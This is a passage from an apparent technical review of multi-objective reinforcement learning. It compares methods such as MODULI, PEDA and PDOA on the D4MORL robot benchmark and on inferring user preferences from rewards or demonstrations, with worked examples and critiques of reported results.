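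They pretrained on one Deep Sea Treasure map for 1 million steps and tested on three variants. In the convex variant, every treasure is best for some weighting of the objectives. The concave variant uses the same map but changes the treasure values so that some Pareto-optimal choices are not best for any weighting. The third variant mirrors the map. The table shows the share of the ten reference points that the search found, averaged over five seeds.

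| Variant | 41 weightings | 121 weightings | Complete fronts with 121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | 84% | 94% | 2 of 5 |
| Convex | 100% | 100% | 5 of 5 |
| Mirrored | 82% | 98% | 4 of 5 |

These are the better results from two ways of generating candidates, so someone who had to choose one in advance might do worse.

The concave result is surprising because the search ranks candidates by a weighted sum. Many of the treasures in that variant are like policy C in the four-policy example, which never ranks first when its rivals are available. The search probably found them because the candidates for some weightings happened not to include the higher-scoring options. If so, a larger pool could make the search worse at finding the concave front while improving results for users with linear preferences.

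On the fruit tree, Azmani and colleagues changed which two of the six nutrients counted as objectives, without retraining. In a single run for each pair, the search found all seven reference points for protein and carbohydrates, all five for minerals and water, and eight of ten for fats and vitamins. But it used 3,050 episodes (50 for each of 61 weightings). The tree has six left-or-right choices and so only 64 paths, and trying each path once would have found every point. The experiment shows that the pretrained agent can produce the right behaviours, but it is weak evidence that the search would work when there are too many behaviours to try.

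### Why the two papers disagree about plain pretraining

Chen and colleagues found plain pretraining almost useless on some robots, while Azmani and colleagues recovered nearly complete fronts from it, but the tasks are very different. An agent that wanders at random for a million steps will reach many of the ten treasures in Deep Sea Treasure, whereas a robot is unlikely to learn to run by moving at random. Azmani and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs varied behaviour from pretraining and that they have not yet shown it works for continuous control.

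The two papers also evaluate agents differently. Chen and colleagues compute one task vector for each preference and score the policy it selects, so an agent that contains a good policy still scores badly if it computes the wrong vector. Azmani et al. give the agent many attempts and score the fronts it finds. They also found poor coverage when they drew candidates only from a simple random distribution, so neither paper supports relying on random task vectors alone. Running the trial search on the plain agents that failed on Hopper and Ant would show whether those agents lacked good policies or failed to select them.

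Some evidence suggests that selection is part of the problem. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, cite two 2025 studies in which the computed task vector was systematically worse than others in the same family. They attribute this to approximation errors in pretraining.

### Is a search by trial runs zero-shot?

The trial search involves no retraining, but Chen and colleagues' definition of reward-free reinforcement learning also rules out further interaction with the environment once the reward is known.

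How much an agent can prepare depends on whether the objectives are new or only their weights. A candidate policy's return vector doesn't depend on anyone's preference, so as soon as the objectives are known, the agent can run every candidate and store the results. Running 100 candidates three times each would take 300 episodes, and the agent could then choose a policy for each later user from the stored results. Adaptation would be few-shot for a new list of objectives and zero-shot for each new weighting. If the agent also recorded the states it passed through, it could often score those runs on a new objective without repeating them.

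Asadulaev and colleagues avoid trial runs by searching with recorded data. For each candidate policy, they use **F** and **B** to estimate how often it would visit each recorded state-action pair, relative to how often the pair appears in the recordings:

ratio(s, a) ≈ (1 − γ) · E[ **F**(s₀, a₀, **z**) ] · **B**(s, a),

where the average is over starting states and the actions the policy takes there. If the policy would visit a pair twice as often as the recordings did, the reward there counts double. The weighted average reward then estimates how well the policy would do. The search starts from the computed **z**_R and adjusts it to raise this estimate, with penalties for extreme ratios and for moving too far from the start.

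They report consistent improvements over existing zero-shot methods on simulated humanoids, locomotion tasks and tasks with distant goals. However, the estimate relies on the same two networks whose errors led to the poor task vector, whereas a trial run would expose such errors directly. The search also doesn't count rewards in places the recordings never reached, so it can't show that a user would be better off there.

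## Can the policy family be learned from a fixed dataset that lacks some preferences?

Most of the agents described so far could try an action and observe the reward. The operator of a real robot may prefer to train it on a fixed dataset, because a half-trained robot can break things when it experiments. But the dataset may contain no examples recorded for someone with the new user's preference.

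### Untested actions and other people's preferences

Suppose that in some state every recording shows the robot turning left, which is worth 5.5 to the user, while a value network estimates that the untried right turn is worth 7.0. An agent that can act will turn right and correct the estimate, but an agent with only recordings can't. Q-learning then copies the 7.0 into its estimates for earlier states. The envelope update is even more likely to pick up such an error because it also uses estimates for other preferences. Many fixed-dataset methods therefore keep the agent close to the recorded actions.

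But those actions suited whoever produced the recording. A run of policy D is a good example for someone who wants to save energy and a bad one for someone in a hurry.

A dataset can lack a preference but still contain the behaviour that suits it. Suppose the robot's recordings come from well-served users with p between 0.15 and 0.85. These users need policies A, B and D, and A is also the right policy for a new user with p = 1. The agent can find A by reweighting the rewards from the old runs, as envelope Q-learning does. The case is harder if the robot's best gait gets steadily faster as p rises, because the recordings then lack the gait the new user wants.

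### The D4MORL benchmark

*Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduced D4MORL, a dataset that later work on this problem commonly uses. It contains 1.8 million recorded runs by simulated robots on six tasks. Five tasks have two objectives, usually speed and energy saving, and the sixth has three.

The runs come from policies that PG-MORL had already trained. The number of policies ranges from about 70 for Ant to 2,445 for the three-objective Hopper. For each run, Zhu and colleagues drew a preference, picked a policy to match it and let the policy act for up to 500 steps. The expert runs follow the policy exactly. In most of the amateur runs, they multiplied the policy's action by a random factor between 0.35 and 1.65 on 65% of steps.

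Zhu and colleagues drew the preferences from three distributions. The widest is uniform over the achievable range, and the middle one covers the same range but favours its centre. With two objectives, the formula for the narrowest keeps nearly all preferences between 1/3 and 2/3. The achievable range excludes weightings that make no physical sense. Hopper can't run without leaving the ground, for example, so no recording puts all the weight on running and none on jumping. *[Re] FairDICE* (2026) notes that the distributions therefore differ between tasks.

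The rule that matches policies to preferences affects every method trained on these labels. Zhu and colleagues divide each policy's returns by their sum, treat the result as the policy's estimated preference, and choose the policy whose estimate is closest to the weights they drew. In the four-policy example, the estimated weight on speed is 0.91 for A, 0.57 for B, 0.36 for C and 0.09 for D. The rule matches a user with p = 0.3 to C, which is worth 6.1 to that user, although D is worth 7.3. If the collection contained all four policies, C would supply the recordings for 24% of evenly spread preferences, though it is never the best choice for a linear user. An agent could imitate these recordings perfectly and still serve the users matched to C badly. How often this happens in D4MORL depends on the shape of each robot's front.

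### Asking for a return as well as a preference

Zhu and colleagues also built a family of agents called PEDA, for Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents, which don't use value estimates. These agents learn to predict the recorded action from the robot's state, the preference attached to the run, and the return-to-go, which is the vector of total rewards the run collected from that step onwards. If a run earned (8, 6) in total and has collected (3, 2) so far, its return-to-go is (5, 4). An agent can learn from mediocre runs without reproducing their results, because it can be given a higher return as input when it acts.

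The two main versions are MODT(P) and MORvS(P). MODT(P) is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, and takes the last 20 steps as input. MORvS(P) is a simpler network that takes only the current step and the average return-to-go. In early tests, the transformer tended not to use the preference when it was a separate input, so Zhu and colleagues attached the preference to every state, action and return.

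Zhu and colleagues fit a linear regression that predicts a suitable return to ask for, given each preference. Asking the robot for (10, 10) would be a mistake, because no recorded run achieves that return and the network has never learned how to respond to such a request. They fit the regression only to the expert recordings, since amateur runs would set the target too low. The agents trained on amateur data therefore also benefited from some expert data, though Zhu and colleagues say that the best amateur runs would have served nearly as well.

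MORvS(P) did best overall. On the widest expert recordings of HalfCheetah, a running robot, its hypervolume was 5.78 million, compared with 5.79 million for the policies that made the recordings. Including the preference greatly helped some agents. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the transformer's hypervolume was 4.89 million with the preference and 0.65 million without it.

Zhu and colleagues tested narrower recordings only on HalfCheetah. With amateur data, MORvS(P) had a hypervolume of 5.77 million after training on either the widest or the middle distribution, and 4.80 million, 17% less, after training on the narrowest. That is still well above the 4.21 million of the narrow recordings themselves. Part of that gain may come from removing the amateur noise. But on the widest recordings, the agent's hypervolume was only 0.09 million higher than the data's, so the agent trained on the narrowest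 recordings probably also reached some trade-offs outside their range.

### Demonstrations that serve the wrong preference

PEDA needs to know the preference behind every recording, which operators often don't. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, assume that these labels are missing. Their agents estimate values and pay a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. For a single preference, the policy maximises

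E[ Q(s, a′) − κ · L_bc(s, a) ],

where a′ is the policy's action, a is the recorded one, L_bc measures how poorly the policy imitates the recording, and κ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty works poorly when the recordings come from people with different preferences. Suppose that in the same state the fast runs use a force of 1.0 and the economical runs use 0.1. If L_bc is the squared difference and both kinds of run are equally common, the penalty pulls every user's policy towards 0.55, which is too slow for users who want speed and wasteful for those who want economy. Lin and colleagues call runs made for a conflicting preference "preference-inconsistent demonstrations".

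Lin and colleagues found this effect in D4MORL. When they trained two policies on all the recordings, each with all the weight on a different objective, the policies had nearly the same returns, and both did worse than the recorded behaviour. Performance improved as they removed recordings made for distant preferences. Weakening the penalty didn't help, and in some runs the value estimates diverged.

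Their first remedy is to filter the recordings. They estimate the preference behind each run by dividing its returns by their sum, and train on the run only for target preferences with a high cosine similarity to that estimate. For a user with p = 1, the similarity is 0.995 for a run of A, 0.8 for B and 0.1 for D, so a cut-off of 0.7 would keep A and B and drop D. D4MORL used the same ratio of returns to match policies to preferences, so the estimate is likely to be more accurate on this benchmark than on ordinary recordings, where measuring energy in different units would change every estimate.

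The second remedy is a more expressive model of the recorded behaviour. A diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, can represent 1.0 and 0.1 as separate options instead of averaging them. The value estimates can then favour the option that suits the user. Lin and colleagues also tried a conditional variational autoencoder, another generative model that can represent several options.

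They use the scalarised update of Abels and colleagues so that one network can serve every preference. Since the best κ varies between preferences, they treat imitation as an extra objective and give its weight to the network as another input. For each new user, the agent makes 30 trial runs to tune this weight, so adaptation is few-shot, and testing 101 preferences takes 3,030 runs in the simulator. PEDA needs no trial runs but does need the preference labels.

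On amateur recordings, the diffusion version had a higher hypervolume than MORvS(P) on both Hopper (18.8 million against 16.8 million) and Ant (6.15 million against 5.81 million). Lin and colleagues say their approach consistently performs best on this data, but in their table conservative Q-learning, which lowers its value estimates for unrecorded actions, scored higher on Ant, at 6.28 million. Imitation is harder to beat on expert recordings, where the diffusion version reached 16.7 million on Hopper, against 19.7 million for MORvS(P).

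Implementation also seems to matter a lot. On the same Hopper expert recordings, conservative Q-learning scored 3.3 million in Zhu and colleagues' experiments and 17.1 million in Lin and colleagues', so the low score is weak evidence that estimating values can't work on this data.

All of these experiments used recordings from a wide range of preferences, so they test whether an agent can separate the behaviours in a mixed dataset, but not what happens when some of those behaviours are missing.

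### Planning with MODULI

Yuan and colleagues designed MODULI for recordings with such gaps. Like PEDA, it uses the preference attached to each run, but it predicts a sequence of future states instead of the next action. They add random noise to recorded sequences and train a diffusion model to predict the noise from the preference and the return. To make a plan, the model starts from pure noise and removes its predicted noise in ten steps. A second network predicts the action that would take the robot from its current state to the first planned state. The robot performs that action and plans again.

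The plans cover 32 steps for Hopper and Walker2d and 4 for the other robots. Only the first planned state affects the next action directly, so errors in that state count ten times as much during training.

The model can also predict the noise without being given the preference and return. To follow a user's request more closely, the planner exaggerates the difference between its predictions with and without them. This technique, classifier-free guidance, helps only if the request is realistic, so Yuan and colleagues changed how MODULI represents returns.

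The obvious approach is to rescale each objective across the whole dataset and ask for the maximum on both. If the robot's returns run from 1 to 10 on each objective, B's returns of (8, 6) become (0.78, 0.56), and no run comes close to (1, 1). MODULI instead compares each run with others made for nearly the same preference:

scaled return = (**g** − min) / (max − min),

where **g** is the run's average return-to-go, and the minimum and maximum for each objective come from runs whose weights lie within a small distance of its own. That distance is 0.001 with two objectives. If 50,000 runs are spread evenly over p, each neighbourhood contains about 70 of them. A good run of B now scores close to (1, 1), so asking for (1, 1) amounts to asking for the best behaviour seen near this preference.

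Neighbourhood scaling nearly doubled MODULI's hypervolume on Walker2d expert recordings, from 2.70 million with scaling across the whole dataset to 5.20 million. Yuan and colleagues also tried a network that predicts the best return for each preference. It did almost as well on expert data but somewhat worse on amateur data, where it had fewer good runs to learn from.

### Shifting a plan towards an unseen preference

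When a user's preference falls in a gap, the planner tends to produce a plan for the nearest recorded preference. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it has memorised the recordings and not learned how behaviour changes with preference. They therefore train a second network, the slider adapter, to capture that change. After fixing the planner's parameters, they train the adapter to match

[ ε(x, **w** + Δ) − ε(x, **w** − Δ) ] / 2Δ,

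where x is a partly finished plan, ε is the planner's noise prediction and Δ is a change in the weights of at most 0.001. This is a numerical derivative, which measures how the prediction changes as the preference moves by a small amount.

Suppose the dataset only includes preferences up to p = 0.85 and a user's preference is p = 0.95. MODULI starts from 0.85, the nearest preference in the dataset. At each of the ten denoising steps, it raises the preference given to the planner by 0.01 and adds the adapter's output, scaled by the same 0.01.

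This works only if behaviour keeps changing in the same way beyond the last recording. Yuan and colleagues give the example of Swimmer, whose movements gradually get larger as the preference shifts from saving energy to speed. The adapter could not find a missing policy in the four-policy example, where behaviour stays the same over a range of preferences and then jumps. If the recordings covered only users with p below 0.3, they would all show D, so the derivative would be zero everywhere and the adapter could not infer that B exists.

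In tests on nine sets of recordings with both ends missing, the adapter improved results in most cases.

### Gaps in the middle and gaps at the ends

Yuan and colleagues create the gaps by sorting each dataset by the weight on the first objective and removing 30% of the runs. The Shattered datasets lose three equal bands from inside the range, which tests interpolation. The Narrow datasets lose 15% from each end, which tests extrapolation. If preferences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a user in a Shattered gap is at most 0.05 from a recorded preference, while a user at either end of the range is 0.15 from the nearest one in a Narrow dataset. The agent must therefore also go further from its data in the extrapolation test.

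Hypervolume is a poor measure of success here, because the policies on either side of a small gap still cover most of the same area. Yuan and colleagues add a measure that they call return deviation:

RD = average of ‖**V** − **R**(**w**)‖²,

where **V** is the return vector that the agent achieves for a missing preference **w**, and **R**(**w**) is a prediction of the best achievable returns. Lower values are better. The table shows the results for the expert datasets, in thousands.

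| Robot | Shattered, MORvS(P) | Shattered, MODULI | Narrow, MORvS(P) | Narrow, MODULI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Hopper | 1.10 | 0.22 | 1.37 | 2.42 |
| Swimmer | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| Walker2d | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.45 | 0.28 |
| Hopper, 3 objectives | 1.60 | 1.28 | 2.24 | 2.38 |

Across the expert and amateur data, MODULI had a lower deviation than MORvS(P) on all 12 Shattered datasets, but on only 8 of the 12 Narrow ones. The contrast was clearest on Hopper. With the expert data, MODULI's deviation was 0.22 against 1.10 for MORvS(P) when the gaps were inside the range, but 2.42 against 1.37 when the ends were missing. On the amateur Narrow data for Hopper, MODULI again had the lower deviation, at 1.33 against 2.88.

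Hypervolume does not reveal the problem on Hopper. On the expert Narrow data, MODULI scored higher than MORvS(P) (20.4 million versus 19.8 million), even though it was further from the target for the users whose preferences were missing.

In discussing their plots, Yuan and colleagues say that MODULI partly fills the gaps in the Shattered data and can "slightly extend the Pareto front to both sides" on the Narrow data. The evidence fits this description better than their abstract, which calls MODULI's generalisation excellent. These tests also differ from MORL-FB's test with few training preferences, in which the agent could still gather its own experience.

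### What return deviation measures

Yuan and colleagues train the network that predicts **R**(**w**) on the complete expert recordings, including the runs they hide from the agents, so it has examples from the missing regions. But it also learns D4MORL's rule for matching policies to preferences. In the four-policy example, that rule assigned C, with returns of (4, 7), to a user with p = 0.3. An agent that ran D instead would give this user 1.2 more utility, but its return deviation would be 18. An agent that ran C would have a deviation of 0, the best possible score.

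The published figures may also not follow the formula. Yuan and colleagues say that a simple imitation agent collapsed to extremely low returns on Walker2d's Shattered expert data, where its deviation was 1,720. If that is a squared distance, the agent typically missed by about 41. The robot can earn up to 2,500 for saving energy alone, so a miss of 41 would hardly be a collapse. The figures therefore look more like plain distances.

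Average utility would be easier to interpret. Zhu and colleagues rejected utility-based measures because they could not collect user feedback, but linear preferences make such feedback unnecessary. Lin and colleagues do report expected utility in an appendix.

Each result averages three random seeds, but Yuan and colleagues once describe these as three rounds of evaluation. The small standard deviations may therefore reflect repeated tests of one trained agent rather than variation between training runs. This uncertainty matters little for Walker2d, where MODULI's deviation on the Narrow expert data was a fifth of MORvS(P)'s, but more for close results, such as 0.14 against 0.16 on Ant.

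### One planner for each objective

PEDA and MODULI learn compromises between objectives from recorded examples of them. *TORA* (Train Once, Realign Anytime; Li, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate diffusion planner for each objective and combines the planners when a user supplies weights. Because training uses no preference weights, omitting a range of preference labels from the dataset need not create the kind of gap that MODULI has to fill.

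An operator can also add an objective by training one more planner, without changing the others. This partly provides the late binding that Azmani and colleagues want, although the new planner still needs data to learn the new objective from. The computation per decision also grows with the number of objectives, because each one adds a planner to run.

In return, TORA has to assume that plans for separate objectives combine into a good compromise, and they may not. In the corridor with an item at each end, one planner would head left and the other right, and a plain average of the two plans would leave the robot standing in the middle. A robot with one planner for speed and one for saving energy might likewise combine A and D without finding B. MODULI can copy B directly if the recordings contain it. Whether TORA avoids such failures depends on how it combines the planners and how smoothly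 good behaviour changes between the objectives.

Li and colleagues report "competitive and consistent performance" on standard benchmarks compared with methods that require fixed preference weights. This is more cautious than claiming to outperform those methods, and it is reasonable given the extra flexibility. It would be useful to compare TORA with MODULI on the Shattered and Narrow data, scoring only the users whose preferences are missing from the data.

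### More recent work on the same recordings

In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy*, Yang and colleagues keep MODULI's 70/30 split and its scaling of returns but train the agent in two stages. The agent first trains on all of the retained 70%, good runs and bad, to learn a broad range of behaviour. It then trains further on only the best of these runs, which is meant to tie each preference more closely to good behaviour. The best runs are those that no other run dominates, plus those that become non-dominated once the first group is removed. The agent uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that learns a direct path from noise to a plan.

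Users can also describe a preference in words, for example by asking the robot to run economically. D4MORL contains no such descriptions, so Yang and colleagues generated them from the weights using fixed templates. Success with these phrases would show that the agent can read the templates, but would be weaker evidence that it can handle a person's own wording.

They report better results than earlier methods on most D4MORL tasks, including stronger zero-shot interpolation and extrapolation. An optional third stage trains on a few runs from the missing 30%. Results after that stage are few-shot, and comparing them directly with MODULI's would be unfair because MODULI does not train on those runs.

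Other researchers have used the D4MORL benchmark to study different problems. *FairDICE* (2025) uses it unchanged to study fairness between objectives, which a weighted sum can't fully express. *AETDICE* (2026) also goes beyond linear weighting. *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* doesn't require users to state their weights.

D4MORL has at most three objectives, so the Shattered and Narrow tests don't show how well an agent would handle six objectives, where the gaps between the preferences in the dataset are much wider.

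## How can an agent infer a preference from behaviour or reward?

To choose a policy for a person, the agent needs to know how much weight they give each objective, and few people can state these weights. Lu and colleagues describe a portfolio manager who cares more about profit than risk but can't say whether profit should have a weight of 0.7 or 0.8. The agent may have to infer the weights, either from the scores its own runs receive or from the person's behaviour.

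### What scores and choices reveal

In the four-policy example, one noiseless score for policy A is enough to find p. If scores are noisy, some policies are more informative than others, and the robot may learn most from one that serves the user badly. An error of 0.5 in the score shifts the estimate of p by 0.06 after a run of A but by 0.25 after a run of B, because B's utility, 6 + 2p, changes little with p.

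With d objectives, the weights have d − 1 unknowns because they must sum to 1, so the agent needs scores for at least d − 1 policies with suitably different returns. The scores must be in the same units as the returns. A caller's rating of four out of five for a conversation is on a different scale, and the agent would need at least one more score to work out the conversion.

A choice provides less information. A user who picks B over A and D reveals only that p lies between 4/11 and 5/7, which is enough to select B as long as it is available. If a worn joint later makes B impossible, the robot can't tell whether to run A or D, because they are equally good at p = 0.5, which is inside the interval. If it picks A and the user's p is 0.4, the user gets 4.6 instead of the 6.4 that D would give. A new environment can cause the same problem by changing what each policy returns.

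Further choices narrow the range. If the user picks A once B is unavailable, p must lie between 1/2 and 5/7. Lu and colleagues describe an older method, convex hull value iteration, that treats each observed action as a constraint on the weights and keeps only the weights that satisfy every constraint. This works badly if people make mistakes. If someone picks C by mistake, for example, no value of p fits.

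### Searching for the weights that earn the most

In the hidden-preference test of Yang and colleagues, the agent receives a single overall reward and keeps its trained network fixed. It draws weight vectors from a bell-shaped distribution with mean **μ** and a fixed spread, runs the policy for each draw, and moves **μ** towards the draws that earned more. It is looking for

the **μ** that maximises E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

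where r is the overall reward and the average covers both the draws and the episodes.

This search uses scores only to find out which policies do well, so it discards much of the information in them. If the user's p is 0.6, every draw between 4/11 and 5/7 makes the robot run B and earn 7.2, so the scores don't move **μ** towards 0.6 in particular. The agent finds the right policy but learns no more about p than it would from watching the user choose B. On the fruit tree, where each fruit always has the same nutrients, an agent that knew those nutrients could calculate all six weights from the scores of five suitably different fruits.

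Yang and colleagues tested the search on six fruit-tree tasks, each of which rewarded only one nutrient. After 15 episodes, the search put most of the inferred weight on the right nutrient, with 0.96 in the protein task and 0.75 in both the vitamin and mineral tasks. A weight of 0.75 instead of 1 does no harm if the same fruit is best under both weights.

The five Super Mario tasks also rewarded one objective each, and the agent had 100 episodes.

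| Objective rewarded | Weight inferred for it | Largest inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| Moving forward | 0.53 | Moving forward, 0.53 |
| Saving time | 0.22 | Staying alive, 0.25 |
| Staying alive | 0.35 | Staying alive, 0.35 |
| Collecting coins | 0.70 | Collecting coins, 0.70 |
| Eliminating enemies | 0.23 | Collecting coins, 0.39 |

In the time and enemy tasks, the largest weight fell on the wrong objective. The time task's five weights were all between 0.14 and 0.25, close to the 0.20 of an equal weighting, so the agent had learned very little. The time penalty is small, which may have made good and bad draws hard to tell apart. In the enemy task, an agent that goes after coins may also eliminate many enemies, in which case the mistake would do little harm. The weights alone don't show how much the mistake matters, because two very different weightings can lead to similar play.

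Yang and colleagues also used the original game's score as the reward. The agent inferred a weight of 0.37 on moving forward and 0.23 on saving time, which they consider consistent with the common human strategy of running for the flag. Their interpretation is plausible, but there are no true weights to check it against. The other tests had true weights but put all the weight on one objective, whereas most users care about several.

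The search also needs a reward for every attempt, so it can't learn from behaviour alone. A game or simulator can easily supply that reward, but callers to the restaurant line would have to give every call a numerical score.

### Working backwards from demonstrated returns

Lu and colleagues' method, dynamic weight-based preference inference, infers preferences from demonstrations, without querying the user. It takes an agent that can act under any weighting of the objectives, runs it under a grid of weightings, and records the total return on each objective. A second network learns the reverse mapping, from returns to weights, by minimising the squared error of its predictions. Once trained, this network infers a preference in a single pass.

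Many weightings can produce the same returns, so the returns don't determine a unique weighting. For the robot, every p between 4/11 and 5/7 leads to (8, 6). A network trained to minimise squared error on evenly spaced values of p would predict the average of that range, about 0.54, where B is still the best policy. Predicting the average always works for clean demonstrations, because a policy that is best for two linear preferences is also best for any mixture of them. Lu and colleagues therefore count an inferred weighting as correct if it leads to the same best policy as the true one.

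Averaging is riskier when demonstrations contain mistakes. If a flawed demonstration could equally have come from a user who needs A or one who needs D, the network may predict a p near 0.5, and the robot will run B, which suits neither user. To prepare the network for such mistakes, Lu and colleagues make half of the training demonstrations sub-optimal by sometimes choosing lower-ranked actions, but never the worst ones.

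They compared their method with two that repeatedly guess weights, train a new agent and check whether its returns match the demonstration. On Deep Sea Treasure, their method identified the right region of preferences every time and took 88% to 95% less time, including training. In a task with moving cars, the squared error between the returns under its inferred weights and the demonstrated returns was at least 95% lower than for either competitor. It also recovered a negative weight in an item-collecting game, where one simulated player wanted a rival to collect less.

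The perfect score on Deep Sea Treasure is limited evidence because the test used the same grid of weightings as training and there are only ten treasures to recognise. Lu and colleagues also averaged the returns of 100 demonstrations for each preference, which cuts random variation by a factor of ten, whereas a real user might give one or two demonstrations. The demonstrations came from the same agent that supplied the training data, with the same even mix of good and sub-optimal runs, so the network had been trained on the kinds of mistake it was tested on.

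Lu and colleagues also tried using the positions the demonstrator visited instead of the returns. Returns worked better on Deep Sea Treasure, but positions worked better in the traffic task. This makes sense, since the demonstrator mostly chooses its route, while being hit by a car is partly luck.

### Comparing demonstrations with the trained policies

*An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* introduces Preference Distribution Offline Adaptation (PDOA), which infers a preference without running anything in the environment. It takes a policy family trained on a fixed dataset and compares it with a small set of demonstrated steps, by default 128 steps drawn from two recorded runs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a preference given these steps is proportional to

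P(**w**) · Π P_**w**(s) · π_**w**(a | s) · P_**w**(s′, **r** | s, a),

where the product Π runs over the steps. P(**w**) is the prior, which reflects how common **w** was in the training data. The other terms are the probabilities that the policy for **w** would reach state s, that it would take action a there, and that the action would lead to the recorded next state and rewards.

The trained policy provides the probability of the action, at least approximately. The first and third terms would require a model of the environment, which is hard to learn from recordings, especially for demonstrations unlike the training data. PDOA therefore replaces the logarithm of their product with

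−δ ‖**Q**(s, a, **w**) − (**r** + γ**V**(s′, **w**))‖²,

where δ sets how much this term counts. The quantity inside the bars is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the return predicted before a step and the reward plus the return predicted after it. (The published equation has **V**(s, **w**), presumably a misprint, since this error normally uses the next state.) If the value network for **w** has trained on steps like this one, its two predictions should roughly agree. A large gap suggests that the policy for **w** wouldn't normally be in this situation.

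This is a reasonable clue but not a true probability. Two predictions for an unfamiliar state may agree by chance, and a random environment can produce large gaps even in familiar states.

PDOA then fits a Gaussian distribution to the resulting probabilities, using 1,000 updates with 64 sampled preferences each. It rescales the mean so that its entries sum to 1 and gives it to the policy network as the user's preference. The policies don't change. If the demonstrations fit a range of weightings equally well, as B does for the robot, the prior pulls the estimate towards preferences common in the data.

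On the amateur recordings in D4MORL, PDOA's average utility and hypervolume matched those of agents that received the true preference. The inferred preferences closely followed the true ones, particularly when PDOA used the diffusion-based agent from Lin and colleagues' earlier work. A simpler alternative, which trained a policy to imitate the whole dataset and then trained it further on the demonstrations, produced policies close to the dataset's average behaviour whatever the demonstrator wanted. This suggests that 128 demonstration steps can be enough to choose a policy but are too few to change one. PDOA still produced varied policies with only 16 steps, though more steps improved the results.

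These experiments favour the method in two ways. The demonstrations always came from D4MORL's expert recordings, even when the agent had trained on amateur data, so the demonstrators made few mistakes. All the target preferences also lay within the range covered by the dataset. A demonstrator from outside that range might visit states where the policies and value estimates are unreliable for every **w**. The prior would then shift the estimate towards recorded preferences, even if none of them suited the demonstrator.

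### Inferring a safety limit

PDOA can also infer an unstated limit, such as how much risk a vehicle may take. Suppose the agent should maximise **w** · **r** while keeping a total cost c below an unknown threshold β. A standard result in constrained optimisation lets us replace the limit with a penalty λ on each unit of cost. The agent can then treat low cost as another objective and infer its weight, along with the other objectives' weights, from safe demonstrations.

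An underestimated safety weight could make the agent break the limit, so PDOA deliberately errs upwards. If the fitted distribution for that weight has mean μ and standard deviation σ, PDOA uses

μ + σ · φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / α,

which is the average of the highest fraction α of plausible values (φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative form). With the setting used in the safety experiments, α = 0.7, this adds about half a standard deviation. If μ is 0.40 and σ is 0.10, the weight rises to 0.45. Rescaling takes back part of the increase, leaving about 0.43 if there is one other objective with a mean weight of 0.60.

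A cautious estimate also helps break ties between policies. Suppose the robot should be as fast as possible while saving at least 4 units of energy on average. The best solution is to run B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time, for an average speed of 8.8. The matching weight is p = 5/7, but A and B are equally good at that weight, so a robot using it might run A every time and save only 1 unit. Putting slightly more weight on saving energy makes the robot choose B, which meets the energy requirement but is a little slower. *An Offline Adaptation Framework* overlooks such ties when it claims that the constrained problem is "uniquely equivalent" to a weighted one.

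In simulated driving and flying tasks, the diffusion-based version of PDOA performed almost as well as an agent that was given the thresholds, with few violations even under tight limits. The version built on MORvS(P) did poorly because MORvS(P) depends on accurate predictions of achievable returns, and much of the data was sub-optimal.

The demonstrations for each limit were the highest-scoring recorded runs that respected it, so they probably went close to the limit. If a person drove well below a speed limit, the agent would probably infer a stricter one. The agent's extra caution shrinks as more demonstrations reduce σ. That is sensible when errors are random, but a demonstrator who repeats the same mistake would make the agent more confident without making it more accurate.

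### Preferences that change during a task

PDOA assumes that all the demonstrations reflect one preference. If a user's p fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the pooled steps would come from both A and D, and the agent might choose B, which is not the best choice for either preference. An agent that works alongside someone can keep updating its estimate instead.

*Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) simulates an assistant that helps someone put objects away. The person picks an object, the assistant places it, and the person moves it if the location is wrong. The preference is represented as a table that scores every object in every location, rather than as a weighting of named objectives. After a correction, the assistant lowers the object's score for the location it chose and raises the score for the location the person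 chose.

A transformer pretrained on 1,000 simulated preferences produces the initial table from recent behaviour. Before any updates to the table, the assistant placed 77% of objects correctly with five objects and five locations, but only 41% with 25 of each. Updating the table takes about 1,250 arithmetic operations in the largest setting, compared with about 400 million to update the transformer.

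In one experiment, the simulated person's preference changed without warning after 10 of 20 episodes. Accuracy fell for every method, but least for the pretrained table. In the largest setting, however, an assistant that kept training the whole transformer recovered faster. Newman and colleagues suggest that the transformer made better use of the larger amount of data. Each correction also updates the table for only one object, so a correction to a cup has no effect on the plates. Learning a few weights shared across all situations, as in the two-phase design, should take fewer corrections, but only if the objectives capture what the person cares about.

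An agent that forgets old evidence detects a new preference quickly, but it also reacts more strongly to a single mistaken correction when the preference hasn't changed. The experiment doesn't measure this drawback because its simulated people always made the right correction.

### When the demonstrator is a person

Real people may demonstrate something other than what they want. Suppose a user with p = 0.8 wants policy A but can't control the robot at full speed, so they demonstrate B. The agent infers that p is below 5/7 and runs B, which gives the user 7.6 instead of 8.2. Averaging more demonstrations doesn't help, because the user has the same difficulty every time. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, cite earlier work in which demonstrations did not match people's true preferences.

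Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, collected demonstrations from people for a simulated household robot that searches for objects. The robot's policy takes weights on five objectives, including speed, exploration and safety. The people acted out scenarios such as searching quietly at night. With the policy fixed, the method looks for the weights under which the person's actions were most likely, by minimising

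L(**w**) = −Σ log π(a | s, **w**)

over the demonstrated steps. PDOA uses the same comparison but adds the temporal-difference term and the prior.

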